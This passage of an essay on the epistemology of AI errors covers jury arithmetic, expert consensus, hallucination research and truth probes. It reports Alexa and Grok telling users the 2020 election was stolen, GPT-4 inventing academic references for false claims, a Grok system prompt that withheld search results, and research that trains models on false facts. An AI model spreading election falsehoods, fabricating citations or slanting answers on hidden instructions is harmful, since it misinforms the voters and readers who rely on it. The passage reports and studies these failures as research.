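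*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues that philosophers should give up the search for such a method. Like Goldman, it argues that a layperson has little chance of settling the technical issue directly, but it also questions whether assessing the experts reliably leads to a better justified judgment. Even if that is right, the tests may still work for a judge in cases like the election claim, where one side has the records and the other hasn't answered the rebuttals. They won't show which virologist is right about COVID-19, but the judge can label that question "unknown", and the presence of well-qualified people on both sides is a reason to do so.

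### Eleven judges and one source

Agreement among many people means much more if each of them looked at the evidence separately. Suppose that eleven judges consider a yes-or-no question and that each has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least six of them are right is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. The sum comes to about 0.92. If ten of the judges instead copy the eleventh, the majority is right exactly when that one judge is right, which is 70% of the time.

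The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that as a group of independent judges grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches certainty, if each judge is right more than half the time. Below 50%, the effect reverses. Eleven independent judges who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only about 25% of the time, so a large group with poor information is less reliable than a single member, even if no one copies anyone else.

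Copying affects unanimous verdicts even more. If the odds start even and each judge is right 70% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, one judge's "yes" makes the odds 7 to 3 in favor of yes. Each further independent "yes" multiplies the odds by 7/3, but a copied one doesn't change them.

| Eleven judges, each right 70% of the time | Chance that the majority is right | Odds that a unanimous verdict is right |
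|---|---|---|
| All independent | 92% | About 11,000 to 1 |
| All copying one source | 70% | 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1 |
| Equally likely to be independent or copying | 81% | About 2.4 to 1 |

The last row shows that if we don't know whether the judges copied, a unanimous verdict is hardly better evidence than a single judge's. Independent judges of this quality would all be right only about 2% of the time, so when all eleven agree, copying is a far more likely explanation. Two judges known to have worked separately give odds of 49 to 9, or more than 5 to 1, which is stronger evidence than agreement among any number of judges who copied.

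Counting the web pages that call the Earth flat, or the 2020 election stolen, mostly counts copies of the same claim. Polling chatbots does the same to the extent that their developers trained them on the same text. The checks on the 2020 count were not fully independent either, since a hand count and a machine count use the same ballots, but they could go wrong in different ways. A fault in the counting software would not affect people reading paper ballots, and a federal judge did not depend on either count to decide whether a witness was credible.

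In Goldman's example, a guru's slavish followers believe whatever the guru says, true or false, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting how many people hold a view is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions can add something even when they aren't independent. One way is through the choice of whom to follow. A newspaper that reprints a news agency's election results hasn't counted any votes, but it may have chosen that agency for its long record of accuracy. If so, its agreement is some evidence that the agency is reliable. Most people who share a rumor make no such choice, so this exception doesn't make the number of web pages repeating a rumor good evidence that it's true.

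The same arithmetic applies to disagreement. If two judges are each right 70% of the time and one says yes while the other says no, the two factors cancel and the odds return to even. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at weighing it. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45 a person. Both have been reliable in the past, so he thinks each should become less sure. Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores their reasoning. If one friend added correctly and the other made a mistake, the first has better grounds, and the two answers don't deserve equal weight just because the friends are usually equally reliable.

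Neither position changes the status of the flat-Earth claim, since flat-Earthers and astronomers are not peers on this subject. Political disputes are harder. If a grader who believes that Trump won dismisses everyone who disagrees as too biased to count, and a grader who believes that Biden won does the same, neither will ever learn anything from the other. To avoid this, Christensen and others propose assessing the other person on grounds that don't assume an answer to the disputed question, such as knowledge of election procedure and past accuracy, rather than on who that person thinks won.

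### Does agreement make a claim true?

When informed people examine the evidence separately and agree, their consensus is strong evidence that a claim is true, but it doesn't make the claim true. If the agreement of experts in a given year made a claim true, a researcher who challenged them would be wrong by definition, and it would be hard to say what the experts were trying to find out. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1878 that by truth we mean the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end, but he meant the end of inquiry, which no judge can consult.

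Agreement creates some facts. The word "planet" means what people use it to mean, and a person becomes president because institutions accept a procedure as binding. "Biden became president" is true partly because of what officials did in the weeks after the vote. But "more people in Georgia voted for Biden than for Trump" was true when the polls closed, before anyone had agreed on it, and later denials didn't change it.

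Mathematics is a cleaner case, because its facts don't depend on anyone's procedures. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions all hold, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. Many computer scientists came to assume it and derived from it that a long list of other problems must be hard too.

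The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a proof on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic then released its own. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained the result two days after OpenAI's announcement in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(a·n·log log n/√log n) steps for some constant a. The exponent divided by n approaches zero as n grows, so for any c > 0, the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

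A model that told a student in September 2026 that 3-SAT requires exponential time was repeating the usual expert view, but a new algorithm has since shown that the claim was false. It was never true, because the algorithm would have worked just as well in 1999. A model that still names France as football's world champions makes a different kind of error, since France did once hold the title. If matching expert opinion made an answer correct, the 3-SAT answer would have been correct in September and wrong by November, although nothing about 3-SAT had changed. Expert consensus can therefore be evidence that a claim is true, but it doesn't make the claim true.

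### Was it reasonable to trust the experts?

A defender of the model can reply that deferring to the experts was still reasonable at the time. A claim may have the best support available and turn out false, just as it sometimes rains when the forecast chance was 10%. The student had no better guide. Anyone who took the refutation as a reason to expect computer scientists to be wrong in general would have seen a counterexample within a month. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture. Researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, and the answer they expected was right.

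The reply is convincing but incomplete, because how much trust was reasonable depends on why the experts believed the hypothesis. Gasarch had written down the reasons about two years earlier and published the old draft after the refutation, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The draft describes the Exponential Time Hypothesis as widely believed. Its support was that many people had failed to find a much faster algorithm, which Gasarch noted was not mathematical evidence, and that Gasarch personally thought it true. P ≠ NP has further support, because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the large class NP. Gasarch wished for a comparable theorem behind the Exponential Time Hypothesis but doubted that one could exist.

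So the experts' agreement came largely from one shared observation, that nobody had found such an algorithm. Although they had not copied one another, asking a hundred of them would have told the student little more than asking a few. The observation was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a long search can fail simply when people have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible algorithms. Fortnow pointed out in a post on Computational Complexity (2018) that showing a problem is easy takes one algorithm, while showing it is hard means ruling out infinitely many.

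Gasarch's draft covered two other hardness assumptions, and both were disproved in the same autumn. A fourth that Gasarch favored, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. If someone had been 90% sure of each of the four, and the assumptions had been independent, the chance that three or more were false would have been about 0.4%. Either 90% would have been too high or the assumptions were far from independent, and probably both, since the same kind of failed search supported all of them.

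Some specialists had been more cautious than the phrase "widely believed" suggests. One of Paturi's collaborators wrote in an undated Institute for Advanced Study talk abstract, *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, that there was "no consensus" on whether the hypothesis and its stronger version were true. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident of such assumptions, including the stronger version, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them soon. That forecast held for more than ten years. Experts can also read the same evidence very differently. In the 2018 post, Fortnow mentions that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams gave P = NP a 20% probability, and calls this nearly 20% too high.

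One can also be too cautious. Aaronson, in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, describes a critic who held that partial evidence "just cannot exist" in discrete mathematics, so no belief about such a conjecture is justified without a proof. Aaronson likens this to the argument that a particle collider has a 50% chance of destroying the world because nobody has proved the matter either way. Decades of failed attempts justified openly using the conjecture as a working assumption.

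In September 2026, a model could correctly have said, "Most computer scientists assume that 3-SAT takes exponential time, but nobody has proved it." A model that said only that 3-SAT takes exponential time was claiming more than the computer scientists it relied on. That claim gets the label "unknown" when checked against the research published as of that month, and "false" when checked against the mathematics. Deferring to computer scientists was reasonable at the time, but it didn't justify stating their assumption as fact.

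The old answer is still a good guide for practical purposes. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that the algorithm behind the main theorem amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A company deciding whether to expect faster scheduling software could have trusted the model's answer without harm.

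A flat-Earther may still ask why anyone should trust astronomers if computer scientists could be so wrong. A Reuters Institute (2026) paper for journalists uses the term "epistemic nihilism" for the view that no sources of knowledge can be trusted. The history of the hypothesis gives little support to that view. Its supporters had always said they had no proof, and they gave it up within days of seeing it disproved. Fortnow had not checked the argument himself when he declared the hypothesis "toast", but OpenAI had supplied a version that a computer could verify, and two researchers had already posted simpler proofs. By late November there was also an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The flat-Earthers with the gyroscope, by contrast, kept their view after getting a clear result against it.

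### An exemption for beliefs that people share

The glossary of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines a delusion as a false belief that someone holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary, but exempts beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept. Without this exemption, a clinician might have to diagnose a whole congregation as delusional for its shared beliefs. The exemption makes sense because a diagnosis concerns how a person's mind is working. People who pick up a false belief from their parents and neighbors have learned it in the normal way, but someone who alone is convinced that the radio is broadcasting their thoughts may be ill.

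Under a similar exemption for language models, a false statement would not count as a hallucination if enough people believed it. This would exempt "The Earth is flat" but not the invented Senate race in Missouri. The exemption has some appeal because it brings the word "hallucination" closer to its psychiatric meaning and may help engineers. They would look for the cause of a popular falsehood in the training text, but might deal with an invention by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know.

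The psychiatric clause does not determine whether a belief is true, so a patient whose belief falls under it can still be mistaken. People usually consult a chatbot to learn about the world, not to find out whether the software is working properly. A voter who reads that Trump won the 2020 election is equally misinformed whether the model made up the claim or learned it from millions of posts.

It is also unclear what a model's culture would be. A person grows up in particular communities, but a model's training text comes from almost every group that writes, including both astronomers and flat-Earthers. Nearly any popular falsehood could therefore be excused by pointing to a subculture that accepts it. If the evaluator picks one culture for the model, perhaps the scientific one or that of the user's country, they must again decide whose consensus counts. Requiring a minimum number of believers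 doesn't solve the problem either. If one voter in five is enough, false claims about elections become exempt, and people could get a new falsehood exempted by spreading it widely.

Psychiatrists have faced a similar problem. In 2006, Vaughan Bell and colleagues studied websites on which people described being the targets of mind control. Psychiatrists who read the accounts judged them likely to be delusional, but the people who wrote them linked to one another's sites and formed a community that could count as a subculture. Read literally, the definition of a delusion would then exclude their beliefs because they had found others who shared them.

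A narrower exemption avoids most of these objections. If the model learned a popular falsehood, the evaluator could record the answer as an error without calling it a hallucination. But the evaluator would first have to show that the model learned the falsehood, and its popularity alone isn't enough evidence.

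## Finding out whether the model invented the claim or learned it

To show that a model learned a falsehood, an evaluator needs evidence of where the answer came from, which is usually scarce. Most developers don't publish their training text, and models don't record which passages shaped an answer. Some researchers have therefore studied why models produce false statements, while others repeat or reword a question to see whether the model makes the same error.

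### How accurate text can lead to false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. The model is unlikely to have learned three different wrong birthdays for one person, so it probably invented them.

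Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing two tasks, generating statements and recognizing valid ones. Imagine a program that reads statements such as "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" and labels each one valid or invalid. Half of them come from the training text, which the argument assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are random errors. A language model can do this job because it gives every statement a probability. It labels a statement valid if the probability exceeds a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A model that does badly at this test must be giving too much probability to errors, so it will sometimes generate them:

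err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, err_IIV is the share of statements it mislabels in the "Is-It-Valid" test, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and possible errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often training examples exceed the cutoff with how often the model's own outputs do. Standard training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

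If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the right date looks no different from the 364 wrong ones. The model then mislabels close to half of the statements, and the lower limit on its error rate approaches 100%.

To estimate how many facts are missing in this way, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species that appear there only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next bird will be a new species. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a model that has finished only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact lower limit, which holds with 99% probability, is

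20% − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples this comes to about 19% minus δ. With a million it drops below 8%, so the guarantee only means much for large collections of text.

A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting training documents. But the first stage of training rewards a model for matching the overall pattern of human writing, which neither strategy would do. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, though Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this by giving no credit for it.

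A model can invent a claim even when the prompt contains the information it needs. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time, but the correct answer is one. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, counts correctly.

None of this explains "Trump won in 2020" very well. Models seldom err on frequently repeated facts such as Einstein's birthday, and the winner of a US presidential election and the shape of the Earth are repeated far more often. Models more likely get these wrong because they copy falsehoods in their training text. The proof leaves out this cause by assuming error-free text. Kalai and colleagues list it as "garbage in, garbage out" but don't analyze it mathematically.

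### When better learning makes answers worse

*TruthfulQA* introduced the term "imitative falsehood" in 2021 for a false answer that the training text makes likely. Given one of its questions, what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 replied, "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

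The best model that *TruthfulQA* tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. This was surprising, since larger models do better on most language tasks, but it makes sense if the models were copying falsehoods from their training text. A model that learns that text more thoroughly should make fewer arithmetic mistakes and repeat more superstitions.

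The result could also come from how the designers chose the questions. They wrote an initial set, tested it on the largest GPT-3 model and removed the questions it consistently got right. That left 437 of the final 817, on which this model was bound to do badly. But GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used to select the questions, showed the same trend. Larger models also did better on control questions that had the same sentence structure but didn't involve misconceptions, so odd phrasing can't be the whole explanation.

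These results are about models from 2021 and earlier. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which collected tasks on which larger models do worse, still listed the finding as a case of unwanted imitation. Since then, developers have relied much more on the later stage of training, in which graders reward better answers. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this stage reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A falsehood can therefore be common in a model's training text but rare in its answers, as the Brennan Center's 2026 tests of election conspiracies suggest. This makes it harder to explain why such a falsehood does appear in some answers.

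### Searching the training text

The most direct evidence that a model learned a false claim would be finding that claim in its training text. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) collected about 150,000 outputs from 14 models, checked the factual claims automatically and searched large text collections for a sample of the errors. They call an error Type A if the correct fact was in the text but the model got it wrong, Type B if the text contained the false claim or a true one that the model took out of context, and Type C if it contained neither.

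An error can be both Type A and Type B. Their example is Barack Obama's birthplace, since web text includes news articles that correctly give Hawaii and conspiracy sites that give Kenya. "Trump won in 2020" must be another, because any large collection of recent web text will contain both the certified result and the claim of fraud.

The causes varied with the subject. When models wrote code that relied on nonexistent software packages, the package names often appeared in the text. For OLMo, the only model in this part of the study with published training data, 28 of 73 names did. Many were real names used in the wrong setting, such as the name of a file in someone's own project or of a package that no longer exists. When asked to describe meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, models produced accounts with little basis in the text,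 where the two people rarely appeared in the same document. The Llama models often gave the wrong college for a US senator even though the right one was in the text.

Some developers don't disclose their models' training data, so Ravichander and colleagues had to search public collections that those developers may not have used. The highest match rate for packages, 21 of 29 for Llama 3 70B, comes from such a search. One of the matching names was "my_class", which a program could easily produce on its own, so a match doesn't prove copying. A failed search doesn't prove invention either, because the text may contain the same claim in other words.

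A search is most informative for obscure claims. If a model lists a Senate race that isn't on the ballot and the race appears nowhere in the text searched, it's reasonable to guess that the model invented it. A search for a popular falsehood will nearly always find matching pages, whether or not they caused the answer.

One answer can also combine a learned falsehood with invented evidence. Ravichander and colleagues asked models for academic references supporting false claims, such as "Chloroquine can cure coronavirus". That claim had spread widely, so a model could have learned it, but the references were often made up. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of such requests, and on average a third of the titles had no match in the Semantic Scholar database. An evaluator has to trace the claim and its citations separately.

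### Asking the same question ten times

Without the training text, an evaluator can still ask the question again. Shanahan and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that made-up answers should vary when the model regenerates them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a number. They sample ten answers to the same question and use a language model to group those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The simplest version of the measure is

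SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. A higher value means that the answers vary more in meaning.

| Ten answers to one question | Groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different invented citations | Ten groups of one | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 |
| The same misconception every time | One group of ten | 0 |
| Seven name Biden, three name Trump | One group of seven, one of three | −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 |

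Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time on average. For a measure based only on wording, the figure was 69%. Grouping answers by meaning sometimes fails. The method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers about the launch date of a British television service.

A widely shared falsehood passes this test. Ten repetitions of "The Earth is flat" score 0, the same as ten repetitions of "The Earth is round". Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover models that are consistently wrong because they trained on common misconceptions, which they regard as a different mechanism with similar symptoms.

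The test can also mislead when the answers vary. A model that names Biden seven times and Trump three times may have learned both answers from people who disagree, rather than invented either one. Variation shows that the model has not settled on one answer, but it doesn't show why. Ten samples can also miss a rare error. If a model names the wrong winner 3% of the time, ten answers will all be correct in about 74% of trials, and it takes 99 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

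Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, use the same kind of repetition to sort errors into two groups. They call a model confident if all ten answers agree and uncertain if the most common answer appears fewer than five times. In a follow-up experiment, four models chose between the correct answer and their own earlier wrong one. The models stuck with the wrong answer 73% to 86% of the time when they had been confident, and about half the time, as if guessing, when they had been uncertain.

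A model's confidence is not enough to show whether it learned a false claim or invented it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confident errors come from false information or misleading patterns in the training text, but they offer this as a hypothesis and did not search the text. The DEEPSEEK example counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, since the model was wrong all ten times about something it is unlikely to have read anywhere. In *INFACT* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, almost 90% of the 888 wrong answers analyzed came with a stated confidence of at least 70%, but some of these may have been overconfident guesses by models that lacked the knowledge.

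### Rewording the question

People who know that Noah built the ark often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. A better question would improve the answer, because the person has the knowledge but doesn't use it.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a test for the same thing in language models. The evaluator repeats a question that a model got wrong, varying the wording, instructions and random sampling settings but adding no hints. If the model answers any version correctly, the error is a semantic illusion. If it answers every version wrong and never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation. If it never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty at least once, the case is "expressed uncertainty", which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination.

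The tests mainly used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with short factual questions. About ten paraphrases were enough for stable labels. Agreement with the labels from the full set of 30 reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Adding more paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

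That share also depends heavily on the instructions. When every instruction asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. After Kim and colleagues added one instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So for most of the errors that had survived every rewording, the model would say it was uncertain if allowed to.

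The test shows whether a model can produce the right answer, but not quite where the wrong one came from. A model trained on both a myth and its correction may repeat the myth when a question is worded one way and correct it when the question is worded another way, which makes the error a semantic illusion. If a model was trained only on the myth, repeating it counts as confabulation under this definition, and so does making up a birthday.

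Guessing is a further problem when a question has only two possible answers. A model that chose between Biden and Trump by tossing a coin would name Biden at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time, and would then be counted as knowing the answer. Kim and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because lucky guesses are rare on open trivia questions. In their data, only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases of a typical semantic illusion got a correct answer. When there are two possible answers, an evaluator should look at how often the model is right, not just whether it ever is.

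Above all, the test requires the evaluator to know the correct answer in advance. Kim and colleagues used only questions with short, unambiguous answers. The shape of the Earth meets that condition, and so does the winner of the 2020 election if the certified result is the reference standard. The origin of COVID-19 doesn't meet it, because if a model names a laboratory leak under every wording, nobody can yet say whether that is a confabulation or a correct answer. An evaluator can still compute the semantic entropy of the ten answers, but a score of 0 would show only that the model is consistent. People disagree even about some questions that seem to have clear answers. An outside researcher who checked 100 of the TruthfulQA questions disagreed with the official answer to seven, though the benchmark's designers suspected that some of these were the checker's own mistakes.

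### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues also use the word "confabulation", but for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no rewording corrects. The same behavior can therefore count as confabulation under one definition and not the other, even though the computer scientist Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

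| Behavior over repeated questions | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, with a different answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always wrong, with the same answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes right and sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

A model that called the Earth flat however it was asked would clearly be confabulating under Kim and colleagues' definition, but not under Farquhar and colleagues'. Readers therefore need to know which definition applies to interpret a statement such as "this method detects confabulations."

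Researchers also define "hallucination" in different ways. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. About 35% of the papers defined it as a confident error, 40% as any factual error and 21% as a departure from a supplied text, while the rest defined it as output that contradicts itself. The team also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. Three quarters chose the cause of the error as one of the most important ways to classify hallucinations. The survey is small, but it suggests that many specialists want to sort errors by cause, even though the available tests mostly measure behavior.

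### Alexa and Grok on the 2020 election

In October 2023, when people asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, it said the election was "stolen by a massive amount of election fraud". The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023) reported that Alexa cited Rumble, a video service popular with conservatives, and Business Insider's *Amazon's Alexa fumbles its facts by falsely claiming the 2020 presidential election* (2023) reported that it also cited the newsletter platform Substack.

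Outsiders could tell that Alexa had taken the claim from a document instead of making it up, because it named its sources. The *Post*'s article also noted that when asked "Who won the 2020 election?", Alexa correctly named Biden and cited Reuters. An evaluator who had asked only that question would have found nothing wrong. The two questions led the software to different sources, but they are not paraphrases, so this isn't an example of a semantic illusion.

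Amazon said that the answers were errors Alexa had given a small number of times and that it fixed them quickly, according to Tech Newsday's *Alexa spreads election fraud misinformation* (2023). But Nieman Lab (2023) quoted the *Post* as finding that Alexa declined to answer the questions the newspaper had flagged but still made claims of fraud in response to others. That pattern fits a problem with the sources better than a few stray errors. The Decoder reached a similar conclusion in *Amazon's Alexa cites an unverified source claiming the 2020 election was stolen* and said that the language model Amazon had recently announced for Alexa was probably not involved.

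Grok's case is harder. There were other replies like the one Claridge reported in November 2025. A *Guardian* article carried by the aggregator Briefly describes false claims in response to several user questions and credits the first report to Reality Check, a newsletter from the misinformation tracker NewsGuard. Several similar replies within a week are unlikely to be a very rare accident. But we can't tell from them how often Grok gave the wrong answer, because nobody outside xAI knows how many users asked and got the right one.

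The content of Grok's reply suggests that it learned the claim. A model could say "Trump won" because it confused the 2020 election with those of 2016 or 2024, which Trump did win. But Grok also mentioned vote spikes and the custody of mail-in ballots, which are specific arguments made by people who deny the 2020 result. It is very unlikely that Grok invented the same arguments independently.

This shows that Grok learned the arguments, but not that they led it to its conclusion. Once a reply begins "I believe Donald Trump won the 2020 election", the most likely continuation is the reasons that people who write this usually give. Grok could have sampled an unlikely opening by chance and then generated reasons that supported it.

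Instructions from the company are another possible cause. In February 2025, users discovered the instruction that made Grok withhold search results because they could read its system prompt (Fortune, 2025). Without access to the prompt, they could easily have thought the model had learned the behavior, since an instruction can also make a model give the same slanted answer every time.

Grok's later answers, which named Biden, would show a semantic illusion only if they came from the same model under the same conditions, and xAI could have changed the prompt, the search results or the model itself in the meantime. To find the cause, an investigator would need the full conversations and the posts that Grok retrieved, and would have to rerun the questions many times on the November version, with and without web search and the system prompt. Outsiders could infer that the arguments came from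 people, but not whether Grok took them from its training text or from posts it had just looked up, or why it endorsed them.

### What a claim's origin can't decide

Knowing the origin of an error helps people fix it. Amazon could have stopped Alexa's false answers by removing a few sources, but removing sources wouldn't fix a birthday that the model made up. The results from Kim and colleagues are consistent with this, although their categories only partly match where errors come from. Methods that rely on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only about 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected around 20% of the confabulations.

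Whether a model learned a claim or invented it is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. A model can repeat a plainly false claim, as Alexa did, or invent one that happens to be true. If a model guessed a million birthdays at random, about 2,700 would be right, and an evaluator who checked those answers would mark them correct.

An exemption for learned falsehoods would excuse Alexa, whose sources are on record, but leave Grok's case undecided until xAI released its data.

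## Testing whether the model treats the claim as true

A claim is contested if people disagree about it, but calling a chatbot's answer a contested belief also assumes that the model believes the claim. Knowing where the model learned the claim isn't enough to show that. A printed pamphlet can contain the claim that Trump won in 2020, but nobody would say that the paper believes it, and the same may be true of a language model that learned the claim from such pamphlets. Someone judging the answer would also have to find out whether the model relies on the claim elsewhere, in calculations or advice, or only outputs the sentence.

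### Can a language model believe anything?

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that chatbots neither lie nor hallucinate. They called ChatGPT's output "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech made without caring whether it is true. Liars have to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a student bluffing through an essay on an unread book does not. Their main argument is that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so can't intend to tell the truth, or has intentions that come from a design aimed at producing convincing, human-sounding text. On this view, "The Earth is round" is as much bullshit as "The Earth is flat", because the same process generates both, and calling only the second a hallucination wrongly suggests that the process broke down.

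Hicks and colleagues are right that a model produces true and false claims by the same process, but it doesn't follow that the model has no beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) replies to similar arguments that we can't infer how a system reaches its goal from the goal alone. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they track the truth about many things because it helps them reproduce. A model that has to predict the word after "New Orleans is in" may likewise do better if it represents where the city is. Hicks and colleagues could accept this and keep their conclusion, since their account is about what the output is for. A bluffing student may know which claims are true, and their account leaves open whether a model also treats some claims as true.

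Other researchers define a belief by the role it plays in behavior. Rowan Wang and colleagues, who trained models on false facts in 2025, said that a model believes a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with it. This definition lets us make predictions. If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, it should use that number when writing software for a smart oven, which we couldn't predict from knowing only that it repeats a sentence about cakes. But an actor also behaves consistently with a character's beliefs during a performance, and a chatbot may be playing a role. Researchers can give people a reason to state their real opinions by paying them for accurate forecasts, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model can't collect the money.

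They therefore propose looking inside the model and set four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. It should be coherent, so that a high score for "Biden won" goes with a low score for "Biden did not win". It should be uniform, so that one method of reading it works for claims about cities, numbers and elections alike. And the model should use it, so that changing the representation changes the output. Each requirement is a matter of degree.

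A critic could object to the uniformity requirement, which is there partly for the researchers' convenience. A brain might store beliefs about geography quite differently from beliefs about relatives, and both would still be beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require any internal representation. They are addressing when it's useful to describe a language model as having beliefs, and they say it probably wouldn't be if nothing inside the model met the four requirements.

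### Building a truth probe

The usual tool for looking inside a model is a truth probe, a small separate program that guesses from the model's internal numbers whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) follow a typical procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They label unambiguous statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", as true or false. They then give each statement to the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. A model works in layers, each of which revises the previous layer's result. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each represents every word or word fragment with 4,096 numbers. Poulis and colleagues record the numbers at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence.

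The next step is to fit a linear classifier to one layer. If h is the list of numbers for a statement and μ is the average list over all the training statements, the classifier looks for weights w that make

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

close to 1 for statements labeled true and close to 0 for the rest. With two numbers instead of 4,096, suppose that h − μ is (2, −1) and w is (1.5, 0.5). The weighted sum is 2.5, so p is about 0.92 and the probe labels the statement true. Researchers call w a truth direction, because moving the activations that way raises the score.

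Finally, the probe has to work on topics it wasn't trained on. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. The probe's score for a single statement is harder to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a score of 0.5 might mean the model is uncertain, or only that the probe is bad at reading the model.

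### How well probes carry over to new statements

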